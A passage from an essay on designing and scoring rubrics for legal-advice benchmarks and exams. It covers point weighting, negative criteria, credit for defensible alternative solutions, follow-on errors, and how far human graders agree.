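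Not every long criterion needs splitting. In a case about fake cigarettes, one criterion asks the answer to distinguish a man who printed counterfeit trademark labels from two others who dealt in the cigarettes. It mentions three people but requires only one comparison, and splitting the criterion would lose it. A simple test for splitting is whether half of what the criterion requires would still be useful to a client. The explanation about transfer records would be useful even without the citation, but a description of the man who printed the labels would not be much use without the contrast.

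### From criteria to a score

The grader decides for each criterion whether the answer triggers it, meaning that the description fits. Each criterion carries a whole number of points from −10 to 10. The score is

score = sum of the points of all triggered criteria / sum of all positive points

Faults reduce the numerator but not the denominator, so a perfect answer scores 100% and a bad one can score below zero. The benchmark result is the mean score over all questions, so a consultation question with 22 criteria, the average for that type, counts as much as an exam question with ten.

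One of *LexRubric*'s examples concerns three creditors with rights over the same car. B has a registered mortgage on it. C has a pledge, meaning the owner handed over the car as security. D later repaired the car and has a lien, the right to keep it until the owner pays the bill. The question is who gets paid first when the car is sold. A model correctly answered that D comes first, then B, then C, and earned the following points.

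| The answer … | Points earned |
|---|---|
| cites Article 456 of the Civil Code and states that a lien ranks before an earlier mortgage or pledge | 0 |
| states that a lien arises by law and ranks before security that the parties agreed on earlier | 8 |
| cites Article 415 and states that timing decides between a mortgage and a pledge | 0 |
| cites Articles 403 and 429 and identifies when a mortgage and a pledge come into existence | 0 |
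| states that B's registered mortgage is older than C's pledge, so B ranks before C | 8 |
| states the full order: D, B, C | 10 |
| reverses the order or ranks the lien below the others (a fault) | 0 |
| is clearly structured into conclusion, legal basis and application | 0 |
| notes that someone should check the actual records, such as the registration | 0 |
| **Total** | **26** |

The published example shows that the answer earned 26 points, but not how many points the missed criteria were worth. The answer missed five positive criteria, each worth between 1 and 10 points, so the maximum is between 31 and 76 and the score is between 34% and 84%. If the three criteria with citations were worth 8 points each and the other two 3 each, the maximum would be 56 and the score 46%. The same correct answer can therefore score well or poorly depending on how many points the experts assign to citations.

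The example also breaks the rule against overlap. The first two criteria both give points for stating that the lien comes first. The 10 points for the full order reward that statement again, together with B's priority over C. An answer of only "D, then B, then C" would get those 10 points.

In the cigarette case, the five criteria are worth 9, 9, 7, 7 and 6 points, for a total of 38. The answer earned 31 points, or 82%. It lost the other 7, or 18 percentage points, because of the exact wording of one criterion, that the two cigarette dealers "may be suspected" of other crimes. The answer said that their conduct fitted those crimes better, but did not say outright that they might have committed them.

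### Testing rubrics on models of known strength

A rubric can follow all six rules and still fail to separate good answers from bad ones. To find such rubrics, *LexRubric* had three Qwen3 models, with about 235, 14 and 4 billion parameters, answer the questions. Larger models in the family are generally more capable, so *LexRubric* flagged a rubric if the scores clearly contradicted this order or barely differed. An AI-assisted workflow then looked for defects in the flagged rubrics, such as vague or overly broad criteria, and tried to distinguish them from mistakes by the models. Legal experts reviewed and confirmed every revision. If a rubric still did not separate the answers well, *LexRubric* dropped the question. About a quarter of the 872 questions the experts had annotated did not make it into the benchmark.

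This is a sensible way to direct scarce expert time. Test developers similarly check exam questions that strong candidates miss more often than weak ones, because the answer key may well be wrong.

The check assumes, though, that the generally stronger model gives the better answer to each question. In the benchmark's own results, DeepSeek-V3.2 came twelfth of 18 models overall but first on the hardest exam questions. That first place may be luck, because the subset has only about 14 questions, judging by the reported averages. But luck has an even larger effect when a rubric is checked on a single question.

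Experts re-examine the rubrics that rank the large model too low, but not those that rank it too high for a bad reason. Suppose one rubric wrongly rewards long answers and another wrongly penalises them. If the large model writes more, experts will re-examine only the second rubric. Even if every repair is correct, the benchmark will drift towards the expected ranking. Experts can also miss defects that leave the ranking unchanged. If the rubric for Weber's case omitted the invoice, the three models might still come out in the expected order, and nobody would notice the omission.

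All three models are from one family, so the repairs could also favour whatever improves with size in that family. Two other Qwen models came second and third in the final ranking, though they may simply be good. The researchers got nearly the same ranking when other models applied the rubrics, but any bias in the rubrics themselves would have remained. A better test would be to rank models from other families using the rubrics from before and after the repairs. Experts could also review a random sample of unflagged rubrics, and judge each proposed repair without knowing which model it would help.

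Dropping questions that do not separate the three models removes those that all three answered well as well as those that all three answered badly. So although Kimi K2.6, the best model in the 2026 benchmark, scored 75%, this doesn't mean that it can do 75% of ordinary legal consultation.

### How much each criterion should count

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria. The rules for writing criteria are close to those above, and points also run from −10 to 10, without 0, but the expert first chooses one of six levels and then a number. An answer would fail without meeting a critically important criterion (8 to 10 points). An important criterion (4 to 7) adds depth or accuracy, and a slightly important one (1 to 3) is nice to have. Three corresponding negative levels cover faults, the most serious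 of which make an answer invalid or harmful.

Because each level has a defined meaning, a second expert can dispute the points given to a criterion. It is hard to argue about whether the definition of a consumer deserves 6 points or 7, but easier to argue about whether an answer could omit it. The experts used the extreme values more often in law than in finance, perhaps because a legal point is more often essential or fatal to an answer, or perhaps because lawyers tend to grade that way.

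Each criterion also belongs to a category, so that researchers can see what a model is good at.

| | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | legal accuracy; application of law to the facts; procedural correctness | financial accuracy |
| Showing the work | no separate category | process transparency and auditability |
| Risk | risk and ethical disclosure | risk and regulatory disclosure |
| Both fields | handling uncertainty; practical utility; supplemental insight; instruction following | the same four |

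Each category's share of the total depends on how many criteria the experts wrote for it and how many points those criteria are worth, not on a fixed weight.

Oddly, the framework has a category for showing the work in finance but not in law. A financial answer earns points for formulas, steps and data that let another professional reproduce the result. The nearest legal category, application to the facts, covers the rights, duties or outcomes that follow from the facts, and an answer may meet such a criterion by stating the right outcome without reasons. Shi and colleagues likewise object that the framework is too general for legal reasoning. In *LexRubric*, by contrast, "reasoning and logic" is the largest of six categories, with about a third of all criteria.

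Other experts reviewed the finished criteria for Akyürek and colleagues and approved 93.9% of them. A typical law task has 17 criteria, so they contested about one per rubric. The reviewers were asked whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, but not whether its points were right. Approving a criterion is also easier than coming up with the same one independently.

Both benchmarks add up the points for each criterion, so an answer can fail a "critically important" criterion and still earn most of the points. If that criterion is worth 10 points and seven others are worth 4 each, an answer that meets all but the critical one scores 28 out of 38, or 74%.

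### For and against negative points

The best reason for negative points is that some bad advice would otherwise not lower the score. In Zeng's case, an answer could meet every positive criterion and then recommend admitting the loan to get lower interest, which would ruin the defence. Negative points also discourage listing every legal theory in the hope that some of them earn credit. And they let the grader look for something in the answer instead of confirming that something is absent. Akyürek and colleagues word all their criteria this way, so the criterion for a fault reads "discusses Section 355" (of the US tax code, where that section is irrelevant).

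One objection is that a rubric can count the same mistake twice. Another question in *LexRubric* concerns a man called Qian, who received a neighbourhood delivery by mistake, believed it was his, and refused to return it when he learned the truth. An answer earns 7 points for saying that this is not fraud, because he deceived nobody, and loses 5 for calling his refusal fraud. An answer that makes this one mistake therefore ends up 12 points behind a correct one, when the positive criteria shown add up to only 24.

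Experts can also deduct points only for mistakes they foresaw, so an unexpected error goes unpenalized even if it is worse than a common one. Negative criteria are easy to misread as well, because "met" means the answer made the mistake and loses points. *LexRubric*'s grading instructions explain this at length, with examples.

There is also a mathematical objection. Suppose Weber's rubric, which has 10 positive points, also deducts 5 points for stating that anyone may return goods. The expert could instead have given 5 points for not stating this. Two answers might each earn 6 of the original 10 points, with only one of them making the statement.

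| | Without the fault | With the fault | Blank page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points off for the fault | 6/10 = 60% | 1/10 = 10% | 0/10 = 0% |
| 5 points for avoiding it | 11/15 = 73% | 6/15 = 40% | 5/15 = 33% |

The requirement is the same, but the scores are not. With negative points, every additional fault on the list can only lower the average. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also use an adjusted formula. If P is the sum of all positive points and N the sum of all possible deductions, it is

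adjusted score = (points earned − deductions + N) / (P + N)

For the version with the deduction, the adjusted formula gives (6 + 5)/15 = 73% and (6 − 5 + 5)/15 = 40%, the same as in the second row. The adjustment removes the effect of wording, but it also gives a blank page 33%. The researchers use the simple formula for overall scores and the adjusted one to compare categories. This makes sense because a category may contain only negative criteria for some tasks, in which case the simple formula would divide by zero.

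Small categories can distort scores even when the denominator isn't zero. If a question has one ethics criterion worth 3 points and one worth −6, an answer that misses the first and triggers the second scores −200% for ethics. *LexRubric* uses the simple formula and averages fewer than one ethics and safety criterion per question. Scores among the stronger models differ most on ethics, from 22% for GLM-5 to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some of that gap may come from how the formula handles small categories.

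Negative points seem worth including for harmful or invented content that no positive criterion would catch. When a fault is just the opposite of something the rubric already rewards, withholding those points is a sufficient penalty.

### Requirements that points cannot buy back

Some defects are so basic that points earned elsewhere should not make up for them. *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026) deals with these before scoring quality. In that study, models wrote legal propositions, which are short statements of what the law is, from paragraphs of judgments by the Court of Justice of the European Union. One model wrote, for example, that a particular EU article obliges a state to recognise and execute a criminal judgment forwarded to it.

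The rubric has three stages. First, the grader checks that the proposition has a "stance", an "object" and a "specification". A proposition that lacks any of the three is invalid, and the object must be a legal norm, not a fact. Second, the grader rates five qualities from 1 to 3: whether the proposition is faithful to the source, general, concise, free of the facts of the case, and free of references to the legal source. Third, the grader gives an overall rating from 1 to 3, which is not the sum of the five ratings. The proposition about criminal judgments got a 2 on the last quality because it named the article, but a 3 overall.

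Xu and colleagues developed the rubric from interviews with two law professors, and experts then tried it on sample propositions. In the main study, a law student and a researcher with a doctorate in law graded 100 propositions by two models, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They found 95 valid, and the other five lacked the object. Faithfulness averaged 2.95 and freedom from case facts 2.96, while freedom from source references averaged 2.31.

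Separating the stages shows that these models, from 2025, rarely got the law wrong and mostly lost points for drafting. The overall score alone, which averaged 2.50, would not have shown this. In the second stage, only faithfulness clearly measures whether the proposition is legally right, while the other four qualities concern how useful it is outside the case. The graders agreed at 0.96 on Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted by lopsided ratings than kappa is. But because so few propositions were bad, this mostly shows that the graders recognise good ones. They often disagreed about the object, the only component that was ever missing.

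The stages also seemed to help a model grade. GPT-OSS agreed with the two experts at 0.91 and 0.93 when it went through all three stages, and at 0.85 when it gave only an overall rating. The experts rated propositions from well-known judgments clearly higher than those from recent ones, at 2.66 against 2.35, but GPT-OSS's ratings showed no significant difference even with the stages. The other two models tested as graders gave everything full marks.

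German law examiners similarly recognize cardinal errors, which can fail a script whatever else it contains. Nagl reports that examiners disagree about which errors these are, and recommends defining them before grading and penalizing them with either minus points or a grade below the computed one. He cites a 2025 Polish study in which a model judge, given the official criteria and solution, gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had failed all three for cardinal errors, with 8 to 37 points. Nobody has tested whether an explicit rule would have made the model fail them too. A fixed deduction of 10 points would not have been enough, so for errors like these, a rule that caps the grade is probably better than a negative criterion.

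### Points for style and method

A legal answer can be correct but badly organised, so graders have to decide how organisation should affect the score. Nagl describes three German practices. In the first, every point is assigned to a step of the solution, and the grader judges method and style within that step. In the second, most points are assigned to steps, and the rest form a separate pool for named qualities such as structure, the opinion style and language. One proposal sets this pool at 15 to 25% of the total. In the third, the grader awards the points in the pool based on an overall impression.

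Nagl rejects the third, because neither another grader nor a model could check such points. Of the other two, he prefers to keep the points inside the steps, where they stay tied to legal content. With a separate pool, good prose can make up for much of the missing reasoning. In Weber's case, the answer that skipped the invoice earned 3 points out of 10. If the steps were worth 80 points and the pool 20, a longer version with the same gap but flawless structure and language would earn 24 + 20 = 44 out of 100, instead of 30.

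A separate pool for style also prevents repeated deductions for the same habit. If a student always states the result before the reasons, a grader who judges style within each step may deduct points for this five times. With a separate pool, the grader counts the habit once, so the student loses fewer points. Researchers can also report style separately, which is useful when comparing models. In *LexRubric*, 14 of the 18 models scored between 86% and 95% on clarity and structure, but between 38% and 70% on legal accuracy. Points for style raise all these models' scores without separating them much.

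That benchmark uses a compromise that works well for models. It treats style criteria, about 5% of the total, as ordinary criteria but labels each one, so researchers can add them up separately or leave them out. Style can still count heavily in a single case. In the cigarette case, a three-part structure was worth 6 points, nearly as much as the conclusion.

The word "method" covers two things that probably belong in different places in the rubric. Connecting a definition to the facts is part of the legal reasoning, so the points for it should be in the step where the connection is needed. Clear headings and readable sentences concern the whole text, and a small labelled group of criteria is enough for them. Nagl would also allow a limited bonus, perhaps a tenth of the points, for good judgment about which issues matter most or for a sound solution the rubric's author did not foresee. The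 grader would have to justify the bonus in writing.

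## Crediting defensible alternatives and handling errors that carry over

A bonus of a tenth of the points is too small to help much when a candidate's whole solution differs from the expert's. Lawyers often disagree about the answer to a legal question, and each answer can raise some later questions and make others irrelevant. If a rubric covers only one line of reasoning, a grader may deduct points from a good answer because it is different, and deduct them again at every later step.

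### What German examiners may not mark as wrong

Germany has the best-documented rules on crediting defensible answers, because candidates there can challenge their exam grades in court. On 17 April 1991 the Federal Constitutional Court issued two decisions on exams that control access to a profession, one of them about multiple-choice tests. The Würzburg administrative court restates the reasoning in *Nachprüfung der ersten juristischen Staatsprüfung* (VG Würzburg, 2020). Such exams exist to keep out people who lack the minimum knowledge for the profession, so in principle examiners must not treat a correct answer or a usable solution as wrong and fail the candidate for it. Where a question allows different views, the examiner has a margin of judgment, but the candidate also has some latitude (*Antwortspielraum*). The examiner may not mark a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate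 has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons.

This protects the candidate's solution but does not guarantee a particular mark. Nagl points out that a defensible solution with weak arguments may earn fewer points than one with strong arguments. A court intervenes only if the examiner's mistake affected the grade, and the candidate has to explain specifically why the solution is defensible.

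The Federal Administrative Court described the limits of an examiner's discretion in a 2018 decision, reproduced in *Prüfungsrecht* (2018), a notice from Bavaria's state attorneys (Landesanwaltschaft Bayern). Courts fully review whether a statement of law is defensible, which depends on the state of legal scholarship, not on the examiner's own opinion. The examiner decides how persuasive the arguments are, how well the answer is organised and how much each part counts, and courts check these judgments only for faults such as an incomplete reading of the script or unequal standards.

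The candidate in that case had to advise clients on every legal point that might help them. The examiners criticised him for leaving out several possible claims in one paper. In another paper, about a football pitch in a residential area, he had not discussed whether a guideline on leisure noise was binding. He lost because examiners may mark down a missing issue if they could reasonably expect candidates to find it in the facts. An expert writing a rubric can therefore require every answer to examine whether Ms Weber is a consumer, but not to conclude that she is one if the opposite is defensible.

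German courts also forbid examiners to penalise the same error twice. Nagl cites a 2018 judgment from Braunschweig that applies this to follow-on errors (*Folgefehler*), meaning reasoning that is wrong, or open to criticism, only because of a decision the candidate took earlier. According to a 2024 judgment from Lüneburg, however, the examiner decides how much a follow-on error still weighs.

These rules protect people's careers, and a language model has no such rights. American courts also leave more to the academic judgment of teachers. But using a single reference path also creates a statistical problem, because the score then partly measures how closely an answer resembles the reference. This error always lowers the scores of answers that depart from the reference, so averaging over more graders who use the same reference does not remove it. It is also easy to overlook, because if 5 of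 100 answers take another defensible path and each loses 6 points it deserved, the average error is only 0.3 points. *BenGER* shows signs of the problem, since its model judge disagreed with human graders most on presentation and on results reached by other paths. Insisting on one correct grade can also mislead researchers when they choose a judge. Nagl cites a study in which judges selected this way performed up to 31% worse.

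### Three candidates and one fork

Suppose Weber vacuums her small flat twice a week and her much larger practice once a week, and the practice takes longer than both flat cleanings together. She signed the contract on 27 February, and the machine arrived on 1 March. She posted her cancellation on 12 March, and the seller received it on 17 March.

Question A, worth 4 points, is whether Weber is a consumer, meaning someone who buys mainly for private use. Question B, worth 6 points, arises only if she is, and is whether she cancelled within 14 days of delivery. For B, the expert gives 2 points for finding that the period ends on 15 March, 3 for discussing whether posting or arrival counts, and 1 for a conclusion that follows from this. The 4 and 6 points come from an example by Nagl; the facts are invented. In the reference answer, the expert counts cleanings and concludes that Weber is a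 consumer.

Kaya counts hours instead of cleanings. She argues that "mainly" refers to the amount of use and concludes that Weber is not a consumer, so step B does not apply. Her argument is as good as the expert's and earns all 4 points.

Lang quotes the definition but writes that a dentist always buys for her business. This is wrong because the statute's test is the use, not the buyer's job. He stops there and gets 1 point for the definition.

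Maier agrees with the expert on A but counts the 14 days from the contract, which puts the deadline at 13 March. He discusses posting and arrival and concludes that posting the letter on 12 March was enough. He loses 2 points for the date and keeps the rest.

| | Points | Out of 10 | Out of the steps that arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya: defensible "no" to A | 4 | 40% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Lang: wrong "no" to A | 1 | 10% | 1/4 = 25% |
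| Maier: new error inside B | 8 | 80% | 8/10 = 80% |

Scored out of 10, Kaya gets half as many points as Maier, although Maier made a mistake and Kaya did not. She loses 6 points for not answering a question that does not arise on her view of the law. Scoring her out of 4 instead is too generous, because she gets full marks without showing that she can handle a deadline. Candidates who are unsure about deadlines would then do best to deny A. Rescaling even helps Lang, whose wrong answer lets him skip the longer part of the exam.

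Lang's case is the hardest to score. He loses 3 points at A for his error. His silence on B is consistent with that error, so a grader who also wrote "overlooks the deadline" would be counting the same error twice. But he did no work on B, so it is hard to justify giving him points for it. The examiner has to decide how many of the 6 points he should lose.

Whoever sets the question can avoid much of this by asking for an auxiliary opinion (*Hilfsgutachten*). Candidates who deny A must then still examine B, assuming that the answer to A was yes. Kaya and Lang can both earn the 6 points, and everyone's score is out of 10. If Lang solves B perfectly, he gets 7. If he counts from the contract as Maier did, he gets 5, because that is a new error unrelated to A. For a benchmark this is probably the easiest solution, since it adds only one sentence to the question. The disadvantage is that candidates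 learn from that sentence that there is more to find after A.

One error can also cause others within the same step. If Weber had signed on 20 February, Maier's mistake would have put the deadline at 6 March. Posting and arrival would both have been too late, so he would have had no reason to discuss which one counts. A grader who compared his answer with the reference line by line would deduct all 6 points for one wrong starting date: 2 for the date, 3 for the missing discussion and 1 for the different conclusion. Maier should at least keep the point for the conclusion, which follows from his own date.

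### Remedies and their costs

When a dispute changes only the result or the reasons for it, Nagl recommends criteria that credit the argument whatever the result. For question A, the criterion would be "gives a reason why private or professional use predominates" instead of "finds that Weber is a consumer". This also avoids rewarding lucky guesses. But the grader has to judge whether a reason is good, which leaves more room for disagreement than checking for an expected result. This approach also doesn't help Kaya with the 6 points for B.

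The rubric needs a separate path for that, with its own points. Nagl wants the points to reflect equal performance, not equal length. An expert might give 7 points for A to someone who denies it, because the whole case then depends on it, and the other 3 for checking whether Weber can return the machine on another legal ground. Kaya would get 7 out of 10. Another expert might split the points 5 and 5, which would give Kaya 5. Neither split is obviously wrong, so the expert should set the points before seeing any answers. Writing the paths can also take a lot of time, since three independent yes-or-no questions allow up to eight paths.

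Heidebach, in *Prüfen im rechtswissenschaftlichen Studium* (2015), describes a method from the University of Munich that takes less work. For take-home papers in public law, the person setting the task distributed 100 points over the sections of the expected solution. When a student chose a different structure, the graders converted the points themselves, using subtotals for the larger sections as a guide. Heidebach calls this their greatest challenge. In 2014, 14 graders shared 427 papers, so different graders could have converted the points differently for the same unusual solution. He replies that graders face this problem under any scheme. That is true for solutions nobody expected, but a written path avoids the problem for the others. He also advises the person setting the task to grade a few papers before fixing the points, which should reveal the more common alternatives. Benchmark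 designers could do the same with answers from several models.

Graders also need a third verdict, "not applicable", besides "met" and "unmet", and they should record why a step is missing. Kaya's answer omits step B for a good reason, and Lang's omits it because of an earlier error. Someone who affirmed A but forgot the deadline omitted it by oversight. Unless graders record the reason, nobody can later apply a different rule to each case. The verdict alone does not determine the total, as the last column of the table shows.

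Separate paths can also lead graders to give too much credit. A candidate might deny that Weber is a consumer and then grant her the refund because she cancelled in time. Nagl warns against grading such a contradictory answer by whichever path scores best. Candidates also should not earn points for unnecessary steps. In the Würzburg case, a candidate had written at length about when a court may issue a default judgment, although the question was whether an objection to that judgment was admissible. The judges agreed that this deserved no credit, because other candidates had rightly left it out. By the same reasoning, a candidate who denies A and examines B without being asked to should get no points for B.

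Answers that take a path nobody foresaw should go to an expert. Nagl would refer them even when a model judge is confident of its grade, because confident mistakes are dangerous. But the judge must first recognise that an answer is different and not just wrong. Experts may also disagree, as three Thai examiners did over two readings of the grading rules. If the expert accepts the new path, it becomes part of the rubric, and graders must recheck the answers they have already scored. Otherwise a candidate's grade would depend on whether the script was graded before or after the expert's decision.

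### Errors that fail an answer on their own

Heidebach would not fail a script for a cardinal error that leaves the rest of the solution untouched. A take-home paper contains many problems, and he does not think a student who gets only one wrong deserves to fail or barely pass. The student should lose only the points for that section. He adds that a blunder at the start can prejudice a grader against everything that follows, and that scoring each section separately helps counter this. If a mistake does affect later steps, he would take it into account there, although the ban on double counting limits how far a grader can do this.

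A related worry is that students could pass by collecting points for trivial things. Heidebach would prevent this by making the minor points together too few to pass, so that nobody can pass without dealing with at least one of the main issues.

His argument is convincing for student papers but less so for legal advice. If a memo wrongly tells a client like Weber that she has until the end of March to cancel, she may lose her money even though everything else in the memo is right. Letting one error fail an answer is therefore easier to justify in a benchmark of legal advice than in an exam.

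If some errors are to count as cardinal, someone has to decide which. Heidebach objects to graders keeping private lists and wants students to know which errors are listed so that they can avoid them. German law, however, lets examiners set their own standards, provided each applies them equally to every script. A written list still seems necessary for a model judge, because the one in the Polish exam let cardinal errors pass even though it had the official criteria and solution.

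The expert who sets the task is the natural person to write the list of disqualifying errors, but should check that it includes no view that serious lawyers defend. Lang's claim that dentists always buy for their business might go on the list, but Kaya's defensible conclusion could not, even though it also means Weber gets no refund. When a grader finds a grave error that is not on the list, the expert should decide whether it is disqualifying, and that decision should apply to all answers.

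### What a court's judgment can settle

Researchers like to take reference answers from court judgments because judges have already analysed the legal questions and their authority is hard to dispute. But a judgment does not show that the losing side's view was indefensible. One of the exam papers in the 2018 case was based on a real judgment, and the appeal court in Hamburg held that its reasoning did not govern the grading. Candidates had to raise every point that could help the client, whereas judges usually discuss only what they need for their decision.

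Suppose a court has ruled that Weber is a consumer and cancelled in time. A researcher then scores Kaya and Lang with the formula Lee and colleagues used for Korean judgments. The tree has two issues, A and B. Kaya and Lang both raise A, decide it differently from the court and get the final order wrong. Each scores 0 + 2 × 1/2 + 3 × 0/2 = 1 out of 10. So a sound argument and a plain error get the same score, which is fair only if the task was to predict the judgment.

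A judgment therefore settles what the court decided, but it is only one authoritative resolution of the legal issue, and an analysis that disagrees with it may still be sound. A client still needs to know what a court is likely to do, so if the highest court has ruled against Kaya's view, her memo should mention this. A rubric can give points for mentioning the ruling without marking her own argument as wrong. Where a precedent binds the lower courts, advice that ignores it may well be indefensible.

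An expert who turns a court judgment into a rubric can keep its issues and arguments, and ask for each issue whether the losing side also had a defensible case. A dissenting opinion or a lower court ruling that went the other way is a good sign that the losing side had one. Researchers can search for both before they pay an expert to review the judgment.

### Testing an automatic grader on the fork

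It is not known whether automatic graders can handle any of this. Nagl, whose search ended on 12 October 2026, found no tests of how automatic graders of legal answers handle alternative paths or follow-on errors.

He proposes a test in which researchers change one real answer in a controlled way and fix in advance how far the score may move. In Weber's case, they could start from an answer that follows the reference and replace its treatment of A with Kaya's argument. The answer must keep its credit for A, and its total must follow the expert's rule for that path. If they then delete the comparison of hours, the score must fall, because the decisive reason is gone. They could also put Maier's wrong starting date into the answer and adjust the later steps to match. The grader should then deduct points for the date and, beyond that, only what the expert's rule allows. Finally, they could add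 a second, unrelated mistake to one of those later steps to see whether the grader still finds it.

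## Scoring by human experts and how far they agree

Researchers test an automatic grader by comparing its scores with those of human experts, so they first need to know how much the experts agree. Lawyers who grade without a rubric often disagree widely. A rubric brings their grades closer together, though the size of the effect depends on the rubric's wording and on how the researchers organise the scoring.

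### Grading without a rubric

In the 1960s, 16 American law schools included the same one-hour question in their final exams on contract law. Each school sent in five answers, and professors graded all 80 on a five-point scale. *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.58 for a single professor, meaning that 58% of the variation in grades came from the answers and the rest came from the graders and chance. According to Nagl, there were 17 professors, and they had no scoring guide. For student writing in general, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) attributed more than half of the variation to chance and readers' personal preferences.

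The average of all the professors' grades was far more reliable, at 0.96. If r is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the average of k graders is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.58, this gives 0.96 for 17 graders and 0.81 for three. Klein and Hart concluded that the professors agreed highly, while Nagl cites the same study as evidence that graders disagree. Both descriptions are fair, but a student's grade normally comes from one professor.

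A German experiment measured such disagreement in points. For *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024), Hufeld had 23 people grade 15 scripts from a mock law exam at the University of Munich, and each script received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had a model solution, but Hufeld deliberately gave them no instructions on how to grade. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on the 18-point scale. Statistically, only 42% of the grades could be expected to fall within one point of the script's average.

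The gap between the highest and lowest grades grows with the number of graders, so it overstates a typical disagreement. By a rough calculation from Hufeld's figures, two graders picked at random would differ by about 2 points, which is still a lot when the pass mark is 4. About one grader in five would fail a script whose average grade is 5. Some of the graders may have been beginners, because Hufeld did not require experience, and universities often don't either for exams at this level.

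### What a points scheme changes

Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, tested a remedy in the same Munich course. Fourteen people graded 16 scripts. Six received only an outline of the solution. The other eight also received a scheme that gave points for each section and a table for converting the total into a grade. Nagl reports a spread of 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it.

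If "spread" means the average gap between the highest and lowest grade, as in Hufeld's study, the scheme reduced disagreement by more than these figures suggest, because eight graders normally produce a wider gap than six. It roughly halved the standard deviation, a measure of how far grades typically lie from the script's average. Achieving the same reduction without a scheme would require averaging the grades of four people. With so few graders, though, one unusually harsh person in the smaller group could account for much of the difference.

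The scheme also fixed both what each section was worth and, through the conversion table, how many points a pass required. Two graders can agree about what a script contains and still disagree about whether that is enough to pass, so the table alone may have removed part of the spread. A third group given the scheme without the table would have shown how much.

### How experts apply a rubric

The test of LEGIT, the dataset of Korean judgments, is a good example of how to organise the scoring. Lee and colleagues drew 44 problems with 300 issues in total, spread evenly over easy, medium and hard cases, and paired each problem with an answer from a randomly chosen model. They hired seven licensed lawyers who knew civil and administrative law and split them into two groups, which marked the same answers and were not allowed to talk to each other. For each issue, the lawyers recorded, yes or no,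 whether the answer addressed it and, if so, whether it reached the court's conclusion.

The written guide sets a loose standard for the first question. An answer covers an issue if it names the issue or mentions an argument that is legally equivalent to the party's. For example, a company might argue that a penalty is excessive because the company acted without intent or negligence and committed only a few minor violations. An answer that discusses whether the penalty is too harsh covers the issue, even if it mentions none of these grounds.

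The standard for the second question is strict. If the court awarded part of a sum, the answer must give the exact amount, the date from which interest runs and the form of payment. An answer that confuses two kinds of joint liability is wrong. But if the issue is only whether an argument succeeds, the answer just has to match the court's yes or no.

The lawyers did not rate an answer's overall quality, and they did not know how their marks would turn into a score. This is a sensible precaution, because a lawyer who knows the formula may be tempted to adjust a few marks until the total looks fair.

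Exam graders need more freedom than this, because students may find sound solutions that the examiner did not expect. Goethe University Frankfurt tells its graders not to follow the model solution rigidly and suggests contacting the question's author about unlisted solutions.

Experts should also score independently. Nagl cites research showing that examiners who grade second tend to move towards the first examiner's grade if they have seen it. This makes the examiners appear to agree more than they do.

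Before the real scoring, graders can practise on the same few answers, compare their scores and clarify the guide where they differ. Large exams also mix in answers with known scores to check whether a grader is becoming stricter or more lenient. When two graders still disagree, a third person can decide. The new US bar exam, NextGen, combines independent grading by two people with such a procedure. Researchers should calculate agreement from the scores given before any discussion and leave out the practice answers, because otherwise they are measuring how well discussion resolved the graders' differences.

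### Agreement on totals and on single issues

The two groups of Korean lawyers reached an alpha of 0.87 on the total scores, well above the usual threshold of 0.67. Lee and colleagues conclude that the rubrics are objective and unambiguous. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because five of the ten points depend solely on whether the answer's final order matches the court's.

Suppose both groups always agree about the order, which is right in half of the answers, and then label the issues by rolling dice. Each case has seven issues. An issue is equally likely to come out as "not covered", "covered but wrong" or "covered and correct", which earn 0, 2/7 and 5/7 of a point. The order, worth 0 or 5 points, contributes a variance of 6.25 to the totals, and the seven issues together contribute 0.60. The groups share only the first part, so

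alpha ≈ 6.25 / (6.25 + 0.60) = 0.91

This is higher than the real figure. The lawyers surely did better than dice, but an alpha on totals cannot show it.

Even an alpha calculated on the issue points alone could miss disagreement about which issues an answer covers. If one group credits an answer with only the first two issues and the other credits it with only the next two, they award the same number of points but disagree about all four issues.

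A confusion matrix, which counts how often each label from one rater is paired with each label from the other, is better evidence. Lee and colleagues made one comparing the two groups of lawyers and another comparing lawyers with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In at least one of these comparisons, the macro F1 was 56%, which is much weaker agreement than an alpha of 0.87 would suggest. Macro F1 is the average, across the three labels, of how well the two raters' uses of each label coincide. Random labelling would give about 33%. Anyone using an issue tree to find where an answer went wrong relies on these labels, so a kappa for each of the two questions would be more useful than agreement on the total.

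In Nagl's overview, experts' agreement in other legal benchmarks is 0.44 for rubric scores in JudgmentBench, 0.49 in LEXam, 0.63 in BenGER, 0.64 in Legal Research Bench and at least 0.84 in PLawBench. The agreement measures differ too much to rank the benchmarks by these figures.

### Three Thai examiners and a missing section

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, traced a disagreement between examiners to a gap in the grading rules. Early in 2026, they gave 42 students and legal practitioners and eight language models a mock Thai bar exam with three essay questions on partnerships and companies. Three qualified examiners had written the questions and reference answers. Each examiner graded all 50 answers to one question, without knowing that some came from models. For five participants, the other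 two examiners also graded each answer without seeing the first grade, so 15 answers have three independent grades.

The researchers left out a practice round because they wanted to measure the agreement to expect when a benchmark relies on a single expert who has not practised with others. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how closely trained examiners could agree.

The examiners used the official regulation of the Thai Bar Council, which assigns points as follows.

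| Reasoning | Final answer matches the reference | Final answer differs |
|---|---|---|
| unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| acceptable | 5–6 | – |
| good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| very good | 9–10 | – |

The regulation does not define "unusable" or "good". The missing definitions hardly mattered for the ten answers to the first and third questions, where the examiners reached an alpha of 0.75. For the five answers to the second question, alpha was −0.34, meaning the examiners disagreed more than they would have by chance. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36.

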